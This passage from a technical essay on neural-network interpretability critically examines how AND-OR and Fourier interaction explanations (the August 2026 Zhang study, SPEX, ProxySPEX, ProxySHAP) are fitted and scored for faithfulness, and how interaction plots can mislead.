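In their August 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues minimize the same sum. Their only constraint is that the error on every masked input stays within a tolerance ε, set at 2% of the average difference between full and empty outputs over many inputs. This limit can be loose for a single input. If masking everything changes the output by only a tenth of the average amount, ε is 20% of that change.

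The sum of absolute effects is a substitute for the number of effects, which is much harder to minimize. However, lists with the same sum can have different numbers of effects. In the three-word example, the two mixed lists have four effects each, and averaging them gives another exact list with the same sum but five effects.

### The August 2026 study

Zhang and colleagues tested image classifiers, language models and a classifier of three-dimensional shapes.

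| Models | Inputs | Features | What replaces a masked feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 and three ResNets | 1,000 photographs from ImageNet | 10 of 25 blocks in an early layer | A fixed vector |
| Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 distillations and Phi-4 (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) | 100 sentences on varied topics | 10 words or phrases | A fixed embedding |
| PointNet | 100 motorbikes, each a cloud of points | 9 parts, such as the seat | The same points, moved to the centre |

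The output was the log-odds of the true class or, for language models, of the predicted next token. Ten features give 2,048 candidate effects, half of them AND and half OR. An effect counts as salient if it is larger than the tolerance. The average number of salient effects per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models and did not depend much on model size.

Zhang and colleagues then cut each list to its 100 strongest effects plus a constant, and compared the result with the model on all masked inputs. R² was 0.997 ± 0.002 across models, so the typical error was about 5% of the outputs' standard deviation.

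For the uncut lists, the 2% tolerance would almost guarantee a score near this level. If the outputs have a standard deviation of a quarter of the average difference between full and empty inputs, the tolerance alone ensures an R² of at least 0.993. The score is more informative for the lists cut to 100 effects, where it remains this high. The R² for only the 10 to 79 salient effects could be lower.

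Earlier evidence was weaker because it mostly lacked such a cut or did not summarize the error in a score. In 2023, Li and Zhang plotted effect sizes for several small networks and found about 20 to 80 salient effects per input. Chen and colleagues plotted the error on every masked input for two versions of BERT, an early language model. But they used all the interactions and had already limited the remainder to 2%, so the errors could hardly have been large. The fine-tuning paper's histograms for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models show errors concentrated around zero, but because δ was limited to 1%, this is largely a check that the extraction worked.

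Qin and colleagues kept only the strongest 3% or 5% of interactions and found small errors. Even these small percentages can leave many terms. There are twice as many candidate effects as outputs, so 5% of the candidates is one term for every ten outputs. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question with 13 words as features, 5% is about 800 terms.

### Why trained models might need few terms

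The group also tries to explain why the lists are short. In their 2023 proof, Ren and colleagues make three assumptions about AND effects:

- There are no effects above some order M.
- The average output never falls as more features are kept.
- The average output with m′ features kept is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m kept, for any m′ below m and some constant p.

Each average is taken over all masked inputs of the same size, after subtracting the output on the empty input. The last assumption rules out a model whose confidence collapses when a few features are missing. Under these conditions, the number of salient effects grows roughly as a power of n rather than as 2^n, as long as positive and negative effects of the same order don't nearly cancel.

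Ren and colleagues checked the second assumption, monotonicity, on 1,000 sentences with ten words as features. They counted how many of the 1,024 possible AND effects were larger than 5% of the strongest one.

| Model | Sentences with monotonicity | Salient effects with it | Salient effects without it | Average bound from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 43 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 80 | 293 |
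| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 66 | 184 |

Sentences without monotonicity had more salient effects, as the theory suggests, but still few compared with 1,024. A short list therefore doesn't require monotonicity. The three-word example isn't monotonic either, because its average output falls from 0 with no words to −0.33 with one, then rises to 0.67 with two and 3 with all three.

The August 2026 study replaces the three assumptions with two. The first is again monotonicity. The second is smoothness: when outputs are scaled so that the empty input gives 0 and the full input less than 1, the step from one average to the next can change by at most C/n, where C is a constant. The bound on the number of salient effects is then

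U = M / (η × ε).

M is the smallest total size that could reproduce the averages if only the sum of the effects at each order mattered. The number η, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the effects' total size that remains after positive and negative effects of the same order cancel. Each salient effect is larger than ε, so the number of salient effects can't exceed the total size of all effects divided by ε. In the formula, M/η stands for that total.

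Zhang and colleagues found an average η of 0.38 for language models and 0.25 for image classifiers. If the scaled output on the full input is close to 1, M is at least 0.98 with a tolerance of 0.02. With these average values of η, U is then at least 130 for language models and 200 for image classifiers, well above the observed numbers.

The argument is weakest at η, which Zhang and colleagues measured but did not derive. Monotonicity and smoothness limit only the average output at each input size, not how much outputs vary among inputs of the same size. Suppose f(S) is |S|/10 plus random numbers that average to zero among the inputs of each size. The average output then rises by 0.1 with each added feature, which satisfies both conditions, but the random part produces hundreds of effects. These effects cancel within each order, so η is small and the bound is too large to be useful. The two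 conditions therefore don't explain sparsity unless something else limits cancellation, and the evidence that cancellation is limited comes from the same extracted effects whose small number the theory is meant to explain.

Ren and colleagues list cases where AND effects are not sparse, including random noise, periodic functions and large OR relations. For example, an OR relation among ten patches of blue sky takes 1,023 AND effects of equal size but only one OR effect, which is a good reason to include both kinds. They also list a model that outputs 1 if the number of kept features is odd and −1 if it is even. With ten features, all 1,024 AND effects are nonzero, with sizes up to 1,024, even though a single Fourier term describes the function exactly.

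### How well random outputs would score

The 100 effects were chosen from 2,048 candidates using the same 1,024 outputs on which they were scored, so some of the score must come from this freedom to choose.

The calculation is easiest in the Fourier form. If the 1,024 outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution, the Fourier coefficients are too, and the R² of any selection of terms is its share of the sum of squared coefficients. A set of 100 terms chosen in advance would score about 0.10. The 100 largest would score about 0.43, because they are chosen after the coefficients are known. Reaching 0.997 would take about 840 terms. For PointNet, which has nine features and only 512 outputs, the 100 largest terms would score 0.64.

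These figures use a different set of functions from the group's. AND and OR terms overlap, and there are twice as many of them, which gives more room for a lucky fit, but a counting argument shows that this doesn't matter much. The AND and OR effects of a single feature are the same, which leaves 2,036 distinct terms and about 10^172 ways to choose 100 of them. For any one choice, even with a constant and refitted coefficients, the probability that random outputs reach an R² of 0.70 is below 10^−177, so the probability that at least one choice reaches it is less than one in 100,000.

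So the tables of outputs do have a short description in AND-OR terms, and the result of 0.997 is not an artefact of selection. The description consists of 100 numbers and the choice of terms. Recording that choice takes as much information as another 18 numbers at 32 bits each.

Beating random outputs is an easy test, though. Masking one more word usually changes a model's output only moderately, so similar masked inputs have similar outputs, and almost any reasonable surrogate would do better on them than on noise. A model that simply adds up its inputs would get an R² of 1 with ten terms and no interactions at all. Two comparisons would be more demanding:

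- The best surrogate with only single features and pairs has 55 terms and a constant. If it already reached 0.99 on the same outputs, the higher-order effects would add little.
- An untrained network with the same architecture also gives similar outputs for similar inputs. If 100 terms fitted it equally well, the short list would not be evidence of anything learned in training.

The first comparison requires no new model runs, because the outputs are already in the table.

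### Ten features that someone had to choose

Running a model on every masked input is feasible only if there are few features, because each added feature doubles the number of runs. Going from 10 features to 20 raises it from about a thousand to about a million. The fine-tuning paper reports 30 to 50 seconds to compute all interactions for one input. To keep the number of features small, researchers have to decide which parts of the input count as features and what happens to the rest.

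For photographs, the August 2026 study selected the ten blocks with the highest average activation for masking and always left the other 15 visible, so even the "empty" input shows the model 60% of the image area. For text, the researchers picked meaningful words or phrases by hand. Lou and colleagues similarly recommend leaving articles, prepositions and conjunctions out of the selection for long prompts. The fine-tuning paper defends small selections by arguing that language models usually rely on only a few parts of a prompt, so fewer than ten are often enough.

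Choosing which words to mask can hide interactions without lowering the score. If an experimenter studying "never fails to impress" masks only "fails" and "impress" and leaves "never" in place, the four outputs are −1, 1, 1 and 3. A constant of −1 plus an effect of 2 for each of the two words when present fits these outputs exactly, so R² is 1. In the resulting list, "fails" appears as a positive word on its own, without its interaction with "never".

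Treating "never fails" as a single phrase has a similar effect. The outputs are then 0 with nothing kept, 1 with "never fails", 2 with "impress" and 3 with both, so they again fit exactly without any interaction. One example in the fine-tuning paper treats "KF94 masks" and "New York" as single features, although one would expect the words in each pair to interact. Merging them is a sensible way to save computation, but it also removes possible interactions from the list, so the number of salient interactions depends partly on how someone divided the sentence.

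Despite both problems, the scores still describe how the model responds when those ten features change and everything else stays fixed. Applying them to the whole prompt requires assuming that the fixed parts don't interact with the chosen ones, which the scores can't test. For images, testing the surrogate on the runs from the study's monotonicity check would avoid this assumption. For that check, Zhang and colleagues merged neighbouring blocks into 13 features that cover the whole map, which takes 8,192 runs per image, so the surrogate would have to account for every block.

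### Different lists with the same score

Even with the features fixed, different lists of interactions can reach a near-perfect R². Chen and colleagues extracted AND-OR interactions twice from the same BERT model on the same sentence, changing only the starting values of γ. The two sets of strongest interactions overlapped by only 21%. With ten features, two random selections of 100 AND effects from 1,024 would overlap by about 10%. Before weak terms are dropped, both lists fit equally well because of universal matching, so faithfulness scores can't be used to choose between them.

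The effects depend linearly on γ, so the sum of their absolute sizes is a convex function, and every local minimum is also a global one. The two lists, which Chen and colleagues describe as different local minima, must therefore be tied for the smallest sum, like the two mixed lists in the three-word example, or the optimizer must have stopped early on at least one of them. A user could tell which by comparing the two sums. If one is clearly smaller, running the optimizer for longer should help. If they are equal, the criterion doesn't determine the answer, and another one is needed. Chen and colleagues propose favouring interactions that several models share.

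The ambiguity also affects studies that compare lists of interactions. Qin and colleagues slightly changed the template around a multiple-choice question, such as by writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the salient interactions changed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two, even when the model's answer stayed the same. They attribute these changes to the model, but some of the change could come from the extraction. Repeating the extraction on an unchanged prompt would show how much.

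In the August 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues concede that AND-OR interactions are "not the only possible representation" of what a network has learned, and that their explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. They still suggest that interactions may be more fundamental than individual neurons, because interactions recur across inputs and models. The R² of 0.997 adds little support for this, because a quite different list of AND-OR terms, or perhaps a list of Fourier terms, might match it.

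## Scores on long inputs: SPEX, ProxySPEX and their rivals

A review of 100 words has 2^100 possible interactions. Even counting only sets of up to five words, there are about 79 million, too many to fit one by one. Zhang and colleagues, who usually work with about ten features, name three algorithms for longer inputs in their paper on fine-tuning. One searches for AND effects directly, but Kang, who led the work on that algorithm, reports with colleagues that it fails in practice because AND effects amplify noise. The other two, SPEX and ProxySPEX, search for Fourier terms instead. Their R² on long inputs is mostly between 0.5 and 0.9, well below the 0.997 for ten features.

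### How SPEX finds the terms

SPEX chooses its masked inputs so that each Fourier term leaves a recognizable pattern in the outputs. In the three-word example, the nonzero Fourier coefficients are 0.5 for the empty set, −0.5 for "never", −1 for "impress" and 1 for the pair "never" and "fails".

Give each word a two-digit label, say 10 for "never", 01 for "fails" and 11 for "impress". Then run the model on four masked inputs, which keep:

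- no words (output 0)
- the words with a 1 in the first digit, "never" and "impress" (output 1)
- the words with a 1 in the second digit, "fails" and "impress" (output 0)
- the words with an odd number of 1s, "never" and "fails" (output 1)

Applying the Fourier formula to these four outputs, with the two digits treated as the features, gives four numbers, each the sum of the coefficients in one bin. A set's bin is the sum of its words' labels, added digit by digit with 1 + 1 = 0.

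| Bin | Sets in the bin | Sum of their coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | empty; all three words | 0.5 |
| 10 | "never"; "fails" with "impress" | −0.5 |
| 01 | "fails"; "never" with "impress" | 0 |
| 11 | "impress"; "never" with "fails" | 0 |

The last bin sums to 0 because it contains two large coefficients that cancel. To tell what is in each bin, SPEX repeats the runs with some words flipped from kept to masked or from masked to kept. Flipping "never" in all four inputs changes the sign of every coefficient whose set includes "never". The sums become 0.5, 0.5, 0 and −2. Bin 10 only changes sign, as it would if it held a single term that includes "never". Flipping "fails" or "impress" leaves that bin at −0.5, so the term must be "never" alone. Bin 11 goes from 0 to −2, which can't happen with a single term.

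A different labelling separates the terms in bin 11. If "impress" gets the label 10 instead, the pair "never" and "fails" is the only nonzero term in its bin, which sums to 1. "Impress" now shares a bin with "never", and their sum is −1.5. Since the first labelling already gave −0.5 for "never", subtracting it leaves −1 for "impress". SPEX keeps identifying and subtracting terms this way until no bin yields another.

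This saves work on long inputs, but not with three words, because the flips already go through all eight masked inputs. In their main experiments, Kang and colleagues use three random labellings of eight binary digits each, which gives 256 bins per labelling. Flipping words one at a time would take a thousand rounds for a thousand-word review, so SPEX flips a different group of words in each round. The groups come from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code used in digital communication. SPEX then decodes which words are in a bin's term from the rounds in which the bin changes sign.

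The other terms in a bin act as noise and can make some signs wrong. With the paper's settings, the basic decoder is guaranteed to recover a set if its size plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. This guarantee covers a pair with up to three wrong signs, but a set of five words only if every sign is right. A refinement that gives less weight to uncertain signs can sometimes do better.

For a review of about 1,000 words, 55 rounds of flips and one round without flips are enough. A single explanation then takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model runs, or about 72 minutes at a tenth of a second per run. The number of runs grows slowly with length, but even an 11-word review takes 16,128.

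### SPEX's scores

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, 20 in each length range, using DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to classify sentiment. The table gives the average R². Faith-Banzhaf is the best fit under uniform weighting with all terms up to a fixed order. Its column gives results for the highest order Kang and colleagues ran, with the order in brackets.

| Words | Terms in SPEX | SPEX | Faith-Banzhaf | LIME | SHAP |
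|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 1.00 (4) | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 16–31 | 209 | 0.97 | 0.98 (3) | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.90 (2) | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| 64–127 | 118 | 0.87 | | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| 256–511 | 100 | 0.76 | | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| 512–1,013 | 86 | 0.73 | | 0.61 | −4.78 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | | 0.59 | −17.31 |

The perfect score in the top row is weak evidence that SPEX can find a short list of terms, because on average it kept 37% of all possible terms for these reviews and had seen most or all of the masked inputs during fitting. The bottom row is more impressive because SPEX used only about 82 terms for reviews of more than 1,000 words and still predicted the outputs better than LIME, which can give every word its own coefficient.

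SPEX's advantage over single-word scores shrinks as reviews get longer, though. Its squared error is 88% lower than LIME's on reviews of 16 to 31 words, 51% lower at 128 to 255, and 29% lower above 1,024. SPEX also uses fewer terms on longer reviews, although these presumably contain more interactions.

A likely reason is that SPEX misses weak terms. In the longest reviews, it leaves 29% of the variance unexplained. Spread over 256 bins, that is about 0.1% per bin, so SPEX can't distinguish a term that explains much less than this from the others in its bin. Several hundred such terms could make up the missing 29%. Some of it could also come from interactions among more than five words, which the decoder is not built to find.

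For the other two datasets, the language model is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has three billion parameters. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the features are sentences. DROP questions require steps such as counting or adding numbers in a paragraph, and the features are words.

| Dataset and number of features | Terms in SPEX | SPEX | Faith-Banzhaf | LIME | SHAP |
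|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.84 (4) | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 96 | 0.67 | 0.72 (3) | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 79 | 0.57 | 0.59 (2) | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.53 (2) | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 64–127 | 56 | 0.51 | | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| DROP, 128–255 | 59 | 0.67 | | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DROP, 256–511 | 57 | 0.48 | | 0.43 | −5.29 |
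| DROP, 512–1,023 | 36 | 0.55 | | 0.46 | −0.23 |

On HotpotQA, Faith-Banzhaf beats SPEX at 16 to 31 sentences with third-order terms and at 32 to 63 with second-order terms. At 16 to 31 sentences, its second-order version nearly matches SPEX (0.66 against 0.67). But Faith-Banzhaf needs many more terms. With 63 sentences, its second-order version has 2,017 (a constant, every single sentence and every pair), while SPEX uses 79 on average. A user who wants a short list might reasonably accept a score 0.02 lower.

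The blank cells are less favourable to SPEX than they look. Kang and colleagues left out Faith-Banzhaf on longer inputs because of the number of interactions it must fit. But an input of 127 words has only 8,129 terms up to order two, and SPEX collects 31,488 outputs at that length. An ordinary server can fit a regression of this size, so Faith-Banzhaf, SPEX's closest rival, could have been run on at least one of the length ranges where it is missing. The table also omits penalized regression on low-order Fourier terms, which Kang and colleagues say typically beats Faith-Banzhaf. They suggest that a more refined SPEX would use this regression when there are few enough features.

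### ProxySPEX: learning the outputs with trees

Butler and colleagues developed ProxySPEX to reduce the number of model runs. It trains a second model, which takes less compute to run, to approximate the original instead of designing the masks. It then extracts the second model's Fourier terms.

1. Draw masks uniformly at random and run the language model on each. For n features, Butler and colleagues use between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) masks, which is about 5,300 for 100 features at the upper end.
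2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Cross-validation chooses their number, depth and learning rate.
3. Compute the exact Fourier coefficients of the trees, and keep the largest.
4. If it lowers the cross-validation error, refit the coefficients that remain.

The third step works from the leaves of a tree upwards. At each split on a feature, a set of features has one coefficient in the branch where the split feature is masked and another in the branch where it is kept. The average of the two is the set's new coefficient. Half their difference, masked minus kept, is the coefficient of the set with the split feature added.

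Suppose one tree in the three-word example splits first on "never" and then on "fails". Its leaves are 0 and −2 when "never" is masked, and −1 and 1 when it is kept. The masked branch has a constant of −1 and a coefficient of 1 for "fails", and the kept branch has a constant of 0 and a coefficient of −1. Combining the branches gives coefficients of −0.5 for the empty set, −0.5 for "never", 0 for "fails" and 1 for the pair. A second tree for "impress", with leaves 0 and 2, adds 1 to the constant and gives "impress" a coefficient of −1. Together, the two trees have the same coefficients as the original function.

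On film reviews of 256 to 512 words and on captioned images, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX for the same R². It was only about three times faster on reviews and five times faster on images, because fitting the trees also takes time. With a larger and slower language model, the speedup should get closer to tenfold.

Butler and colleagues also report that ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, a penalized regression on single features. Adding masks kept improving ProxySPEX after LASSO had nearly stopped improving. SPEX matched LASSO only at the larger budgets. This is consistent with the results in the SPEX paper, which used a much larger budget. For 100 sentences from HotpotQA, SPEX had 31,488 model runs in its own paper and at most about 5,300 in this comparison.

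It is unclear which language models produced the question-answering scores. The main text of the ProxySPEX paper names Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for HotpotQA and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for DROP, while the appendix names an 8-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for both. The main text also gives the output as perplexity, while the appendix gives it as log-perplexity. Anyone reproducing these scores would have to check the code or ask. The results for reviews and images don't have this problem.

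### Hierarchy among interactions

Trees can find interactions with few masks if the interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a large coefficient for a set of features comes with large coefficients for some of its subsets. A tree's first split is the one that most reduces the error by itself. If "never" matters on its own, the tree splits on it early, and later splits can then show that the effect of "fails" depends on it.

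To measure hierarchy, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images until R² exceeded 0.9, then listed the feature sets with the largest coefficients. Each listed set is scored by removing one feature at a time and finding the share of the resulting smaller sets that are also on the list. The direct subset rate is the average of these scores. In the three-word example, the list contains the empty set, "never", "impress" and the pair "never" and "fails". The first three score 1. The pair scores ½, because "never" is on the list and "fails" is not. The average is 7/8.

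The direct subset rate was above 80% for both reviews and images, but this is weaker evidence of hierarchy than it seems, because a single feature always scores 1 if the constant is on the list. A list of 160 single words and 40 unrelated pairs would therefore reach 80% with no hierarchy. The staircase rate is more convincing. It is the share of listed sets that one can build up one feature at a time without leaving the list, and it was nearly 100%. The list with the unrelated pairs would score only 80%.

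Some of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier form. A single AND effect among five words has Fourier coefficients of equal size for all 32 subsets, so it is perfectly hierarchical, even though no smaller group has any effect. A model with a few strong AND effects would therefore be expected to have high rates of hierarchy. High rates make trees a sensible choice of proxy, but they don't show that the model builds large interactions out of smaller ones.

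Butler and colleagues found that gradient-boosted trees clearly outperformed LASSO, random forests and neural networks on a hierarchical function but performed poorly on one without hierarchy. The second function was simulated with ten Fourier terms, each for a random set of five features, and no lower-order terms. No single split reduces the error on such a function, so a tree has no guide for its first splits. SPEX doesn't rely on lower-order terms to find higher-order ones, so it is probably the better choice if an experimenter suspects this kind of structure.

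### How R² grows with the number of terms

A single R² depends on how many terms the experimenter keeps. Plotting R² against the number of terms shows how much each extra term adds. Under uniform weighting, with exact Fourier coefficients, each term other than the constant adds its squared coefficient divided by the variance of the output. In the three-word example, the variance is 2.25. The constant and one of the two largest terms give an R² of 0.44, adding the other raises it to 0.89, and adding "never" raises it to 1. If the terms are added from largest to smallest, the curve never falls and each step is no larger than the one before.

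When coefficients are estimated, adding a term improves R² only if the error in its coefficient is smaller than the coefficient. Weak terms can therefore make a surrogate worse, and the R² curve can flatten or fall even though the model has more interactions to find.

For ProxySPEX, the curve levels off at about 200 terms, for both film reviews and images. This may be because the language model's behaviour has only about 200 important terms, or because the trees that supply the terms were fitted to only a few thousand outputs, which limits what they can learn. An experimenter can distinguish the two explanations by fitting the trees again with more masks. If the plateau rises or moves to the right, the number of masks was at least part of the limit. Butler and colleagues plot the curve for several numbers of masks, and separately find that R² keeps improving with more masks, which suggests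 that the trees had not yet learned everything.

### ProxySHAP, and error in an index

The most direct challenge to ProxySPEX is ProxySHAP, which Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, test on 54 datasets. It also fits trees to the outputs on masked inputs, but it has a different goal. SPEX and ProxySPEX try to reproduce the model's outputs. ProxySHAP tries to estimate the values of an interaction index, such as the extension of Shapley values to pairs. Its main measure of error is

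Σ (estimated value − true value)² / Σ (true value)²,

where the sums run over interactions and not over masked inputs.

An estimate can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the three-word example, an estimator that returned the exact Shapley values (1, 0 and 2) would have an error of 0 in the index, but these values have an R² of only 0.11 when used as a surrogate. The reverse happens in the ten-word review where "impress" adds 2 and the presence of all ten words adds another 3. The surrogate that includes only "impress" has an R² of 0.99, but its Shapley values are 2 for "impress" and 0 for each other word. The true values are 2.3 and 0.3, so its error in the index is 15%.

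ProxySHAP computes the index of the trees exactly, and much faster than ProxySPEX, which goes through Fourier coefficients whose number can grow as 4^d for trees of depth d. It can then estimate the index of the trees' errors and add it as a correction. The correction is noisy, and for Shapley interactions of order k among n features, its variance can grow as n^(k−1) divided by the number of masked inputs. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when there are far more masked inputs than n^(k−1). For triples among 60 features, that means far more than 3,600 masked inputs.

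ProxySHAP usually had a lower error than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. The comparison is limited evidence about long texts, because measuring the error requires the true values, which are rarely available for language models with many features. The only purely textual dataset has 14 features. On the datasets with more than 1,000 features, the model being explained is a set of gradient-boosted trees, which may favour a tree-based proxy, as Thies and colleagues acknowledge.

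Second, they ran ProxySPEX with default settings of 100 trees, instead of the 500 to 5,000 that Butler and colleagues choose from by cross-validation. They also kept only enough Fourier terms to cover 95% of the sum of squared coefficients. With a higher cutoff, ProxySPEX came closer to ProxySHAP. If the constant counts toward the 95%, as the printed formula implies, the rule can discard far more than 5% of the variance. Adding 5 to every output in the three-word example changes no interaction, but it raises the constant to 5.5, whose square is 93% of the sum. The rule would then keep only one of the three other terms, for an R² of 0.44.

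Thies and colleagues report an R² for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and found that ProxySHAP needed fewer model runs than ProxySPEX to reach the same score. However, their formula divides by the sum of squared outputs without first subtracting their average. In the shifted example, a surrogate that always predicts the average would score 0.93 by this formula and 0 by the usual one. The scores can be used to compare methods on the same outputs, but they can't be compared with the R² values for SPEX.

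### Rivals that leave out interactions

Some recent methods for large inputs ignore interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to find the attention heads, small components of a language model, that matter most for solving maths problems. It performed about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500, and it searched all 1,024 heads while ProxySPEX searched only 96. ProxySPEX had a tenth of the budget that Butler and colleagues used in similar experiments, so the comparison tests how the methods perform with very few evaluations. The comparison measured how much accuracy dropped after removing five heads, which requires finding important heads but not predicting the output for every combination of them.

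In *Focus-LIME*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that when a long text has very many features, methods that score each one spread the credit too thinly to be faithful. They use a second model to choose which part of the text to vary, then use the target model to compute detailed scores only within that part. The same approach could make it practical to compute interactions on long documents. The resulting R² would describe only the part that varies, just as R² in AND-OR studies describes only the hand-picked features.

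*CUBE* (2025) groups SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP as methods that separate effects by estimating them jointly in a fitted representation. An error in one term can therefore distort others, particularly when the experimenter converts the results into a different form.

### What one can say with a score of 0.5 to 0.7

Most of SPEX's scores on question answering are in this range, and its score on the longest reviews is just above it. At an R² of 0.5, the typical error is 71% of the standard deviation of the outputs, and at 0.7 it is 55%. If the outputs and predictions are roughly normally distributed, a least-squares surrogate correctly predicts whether an output is above or below average for 75% of masked inputs at 0.5 and 82% at 0.7, compared with 50% for guessing. A surrogate this accurate is useful for seeing broad tendencies, but too unreliable for predicting the model's output on a particular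 masked input.

A score in this range doesn't by itself rule out a missing major interaction. In the three-word example, the best single-word surrogate reaches 0.56 without the interaction between "never" and "fails". SPEX's search makes such an omission less likely, since a term that explains several percent of the variance should stand out in its bin. But absence from the list is still poor evidence that an interaction doesn't exist, especially if it would be weak or involve more than five features.

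Comparisons with single-feature methods are better supported. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) treats SPEX's descriptive accuracy on HotpotQA as verified because its faithfulness is 20% higher than that of methods without interactions. On inputs of 64 to 127 sentences, SPEX scores 0.63, compared with 0.53 without interactions, which is good evidence that interactions help predict the model's outputs. But "verified" is too strong for the explanation as a whole, because it leaves 37% of the variance unexplained.

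A listed term can be well established even when the list is incomplete. We can check a term by subtracting the average from the outputs on the test masks, reversing the sign of outputs whose masks keep an odd number of the term's features, and taking the mean. This estimates the term's Fourier coefficient without the surrogate or new model runs. With 10,000 test masks, the standard error is about 1% of the outputs' standard deviation. In the longest reviews, SPEX's 82 terms explain 71% of the variance, an average of about 0.9% each, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 9% of the standard deviation. A typical term would therefore be about nine standard errors from zero.

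This check doesn't work for AND effects, because computing a set's AND effect also requires the Fourier coefficients of all larger sets that contain it. In the surrogate with an R² of 0.56, the coefficient for "never" is correct at −0.5, but converting it without the missing pair gives "never" an AND effect of 1 instead of the correct −1.

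## Interaction strength in explanation plots, and why it is not faithfulness

Most people encounter interaction explanations as plots in which a longer bar or thicker line means a stronger interaction. Strength is the size of one coefficient in the surrogate, while faithfulness is how well the whole surrogate predicts the model's output. Common plots show only strength, so the plot of a surrogate with a negative R² can look as convincing as the plot of a perfect surrogate.

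### What the plots draw

The *Visualization Catalog* for the shapiq package demonstrates many kinds of plot on a model of Californian house prices. A force plot shows each interaction raising or lowering the prediction from a baseline, and a waterfall plot does the same but merges small interactions into an "other" bar. A network plot draws features as circles and pairwise interactions as lines between them. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues explain in *shapiq* that larger circles mean stronger individual effects, thicker and more opaque lines mean stronger interactions, and red is positive and blue negative. In shapiq's *UpSet Plot*, each interaction has a vertical bar above a grid that marks the features involved, and the user sets the number of bars.

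Kang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about a harmless version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. In the SPEX plot for this problem, green highlights mark words and interactions that push the model toward the correct answer, and red highlights mark those that push it away. One red interaction links both mentions of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". Based on this, Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original problem.

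Quanshi Zhang's group uses two other plots. One sorts all effects by absolute size. The other shows two bars for each order, one for the sum of the positive effects and one for the sum of the negative effects.

None of these plots shows the surrogate's error. The printout behind shapiq's house plots includes the index, the baseline, the nine interactions at the top and bottom of the list, and the number of model evaluations (200), but no measure of fit. Eight features give only 256 masked inputs, so computing R² over all of them would have taken little compute.

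A waterfall plot can look complete because its bars end at the model's output. In the three-word example, the AND effects are −1 for "never", −2 for "fails", 2 for "impress" and 4 for "never fails". A plot that displays only "never fails" would add an "other" bar of −1 and end correctly at 3. But that bar combines three effects that switch on and off separately, and it gives their total only for the full sentence.

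### How much of R² belongs to a Fourier term

Strength and faithfulness are directly linked in the Fourier form. Under uniform masks, the terms are uncorrelated, and each one except the constant has a variance of F(T)². With exact coefficients, the share of R² that belongs to T is therefore

F(T)² / Σ F(U)², over all non-empty sets U.

In the three-word example, the coefficients are −0.5 for "never", −1 for "impress" and 1 for "never fails". Their squares sum to 2.25, so their shares of R² are 11%, 44% and 44%. The bar for "never" is half as long as the bar for "impress" but accounts for a quarter as much of R². Plotting squared coefficients would make the bar lengths proportional to the shares.

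The rule changes when the coefficients are estimates. If the true coefficient is F and the surrogate uses F̂, the term contributes

F̂ × (2F − F̂) / variance of the output.

If a term's true coefficient is 1, an estimate of 1 adds the term's full share to R², and an estimate of 2 adds nothing. An estimate of 3 makes R² worse than leaving the term out, even though it has the longest bar of the three.

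The same squares also give a score for single words, called influence, which Butler and colleagues include in their table of conversions. A word's influence is the sum of F(T)² over every set T that contains it. In the example, it is 1.25 for "never", 1 for "fails" and 1 for "impress". Dividing by the variance gives the R² that a surrogate must lose if it ignores the word, which is 56%, 44% and 44% respectively. These add up to more than 100% because the pair's square is counted for both of its words. "Fails" has a Shapley value of 0, so a plot of Shapley values would show no bar for it, even though it accounts for 44% of R².

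### Why AND bars have no such rule

An AND effect of order k is active on only one in 2^k masked inputs. If its size is a, its variance by itself is

a² × 2^(−k) × (1 − 2^(−k)).

For an effect of 4, this gives:

| Order | Masked inputs with the effect | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 |
| 2 | 25% | 3 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.75 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.016 |

All five effects would have bars of the same length, but the single-word effect causes about eight times as much variance as the five-word effect. (An OR effect has the same variance as an AND effect of the same size and order, because it is absent on one in 2^k masked inputs.)

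These variances are not shares of R², because AND effects overlap. Whenever "never fails" is active, the effects of "never" and "fails" are active too. Two AND effects a(S) and a(T) have a covariance of

a(S) × a(T) × (2^(−|S∪T|) − 2^(−|S|−|T|)),

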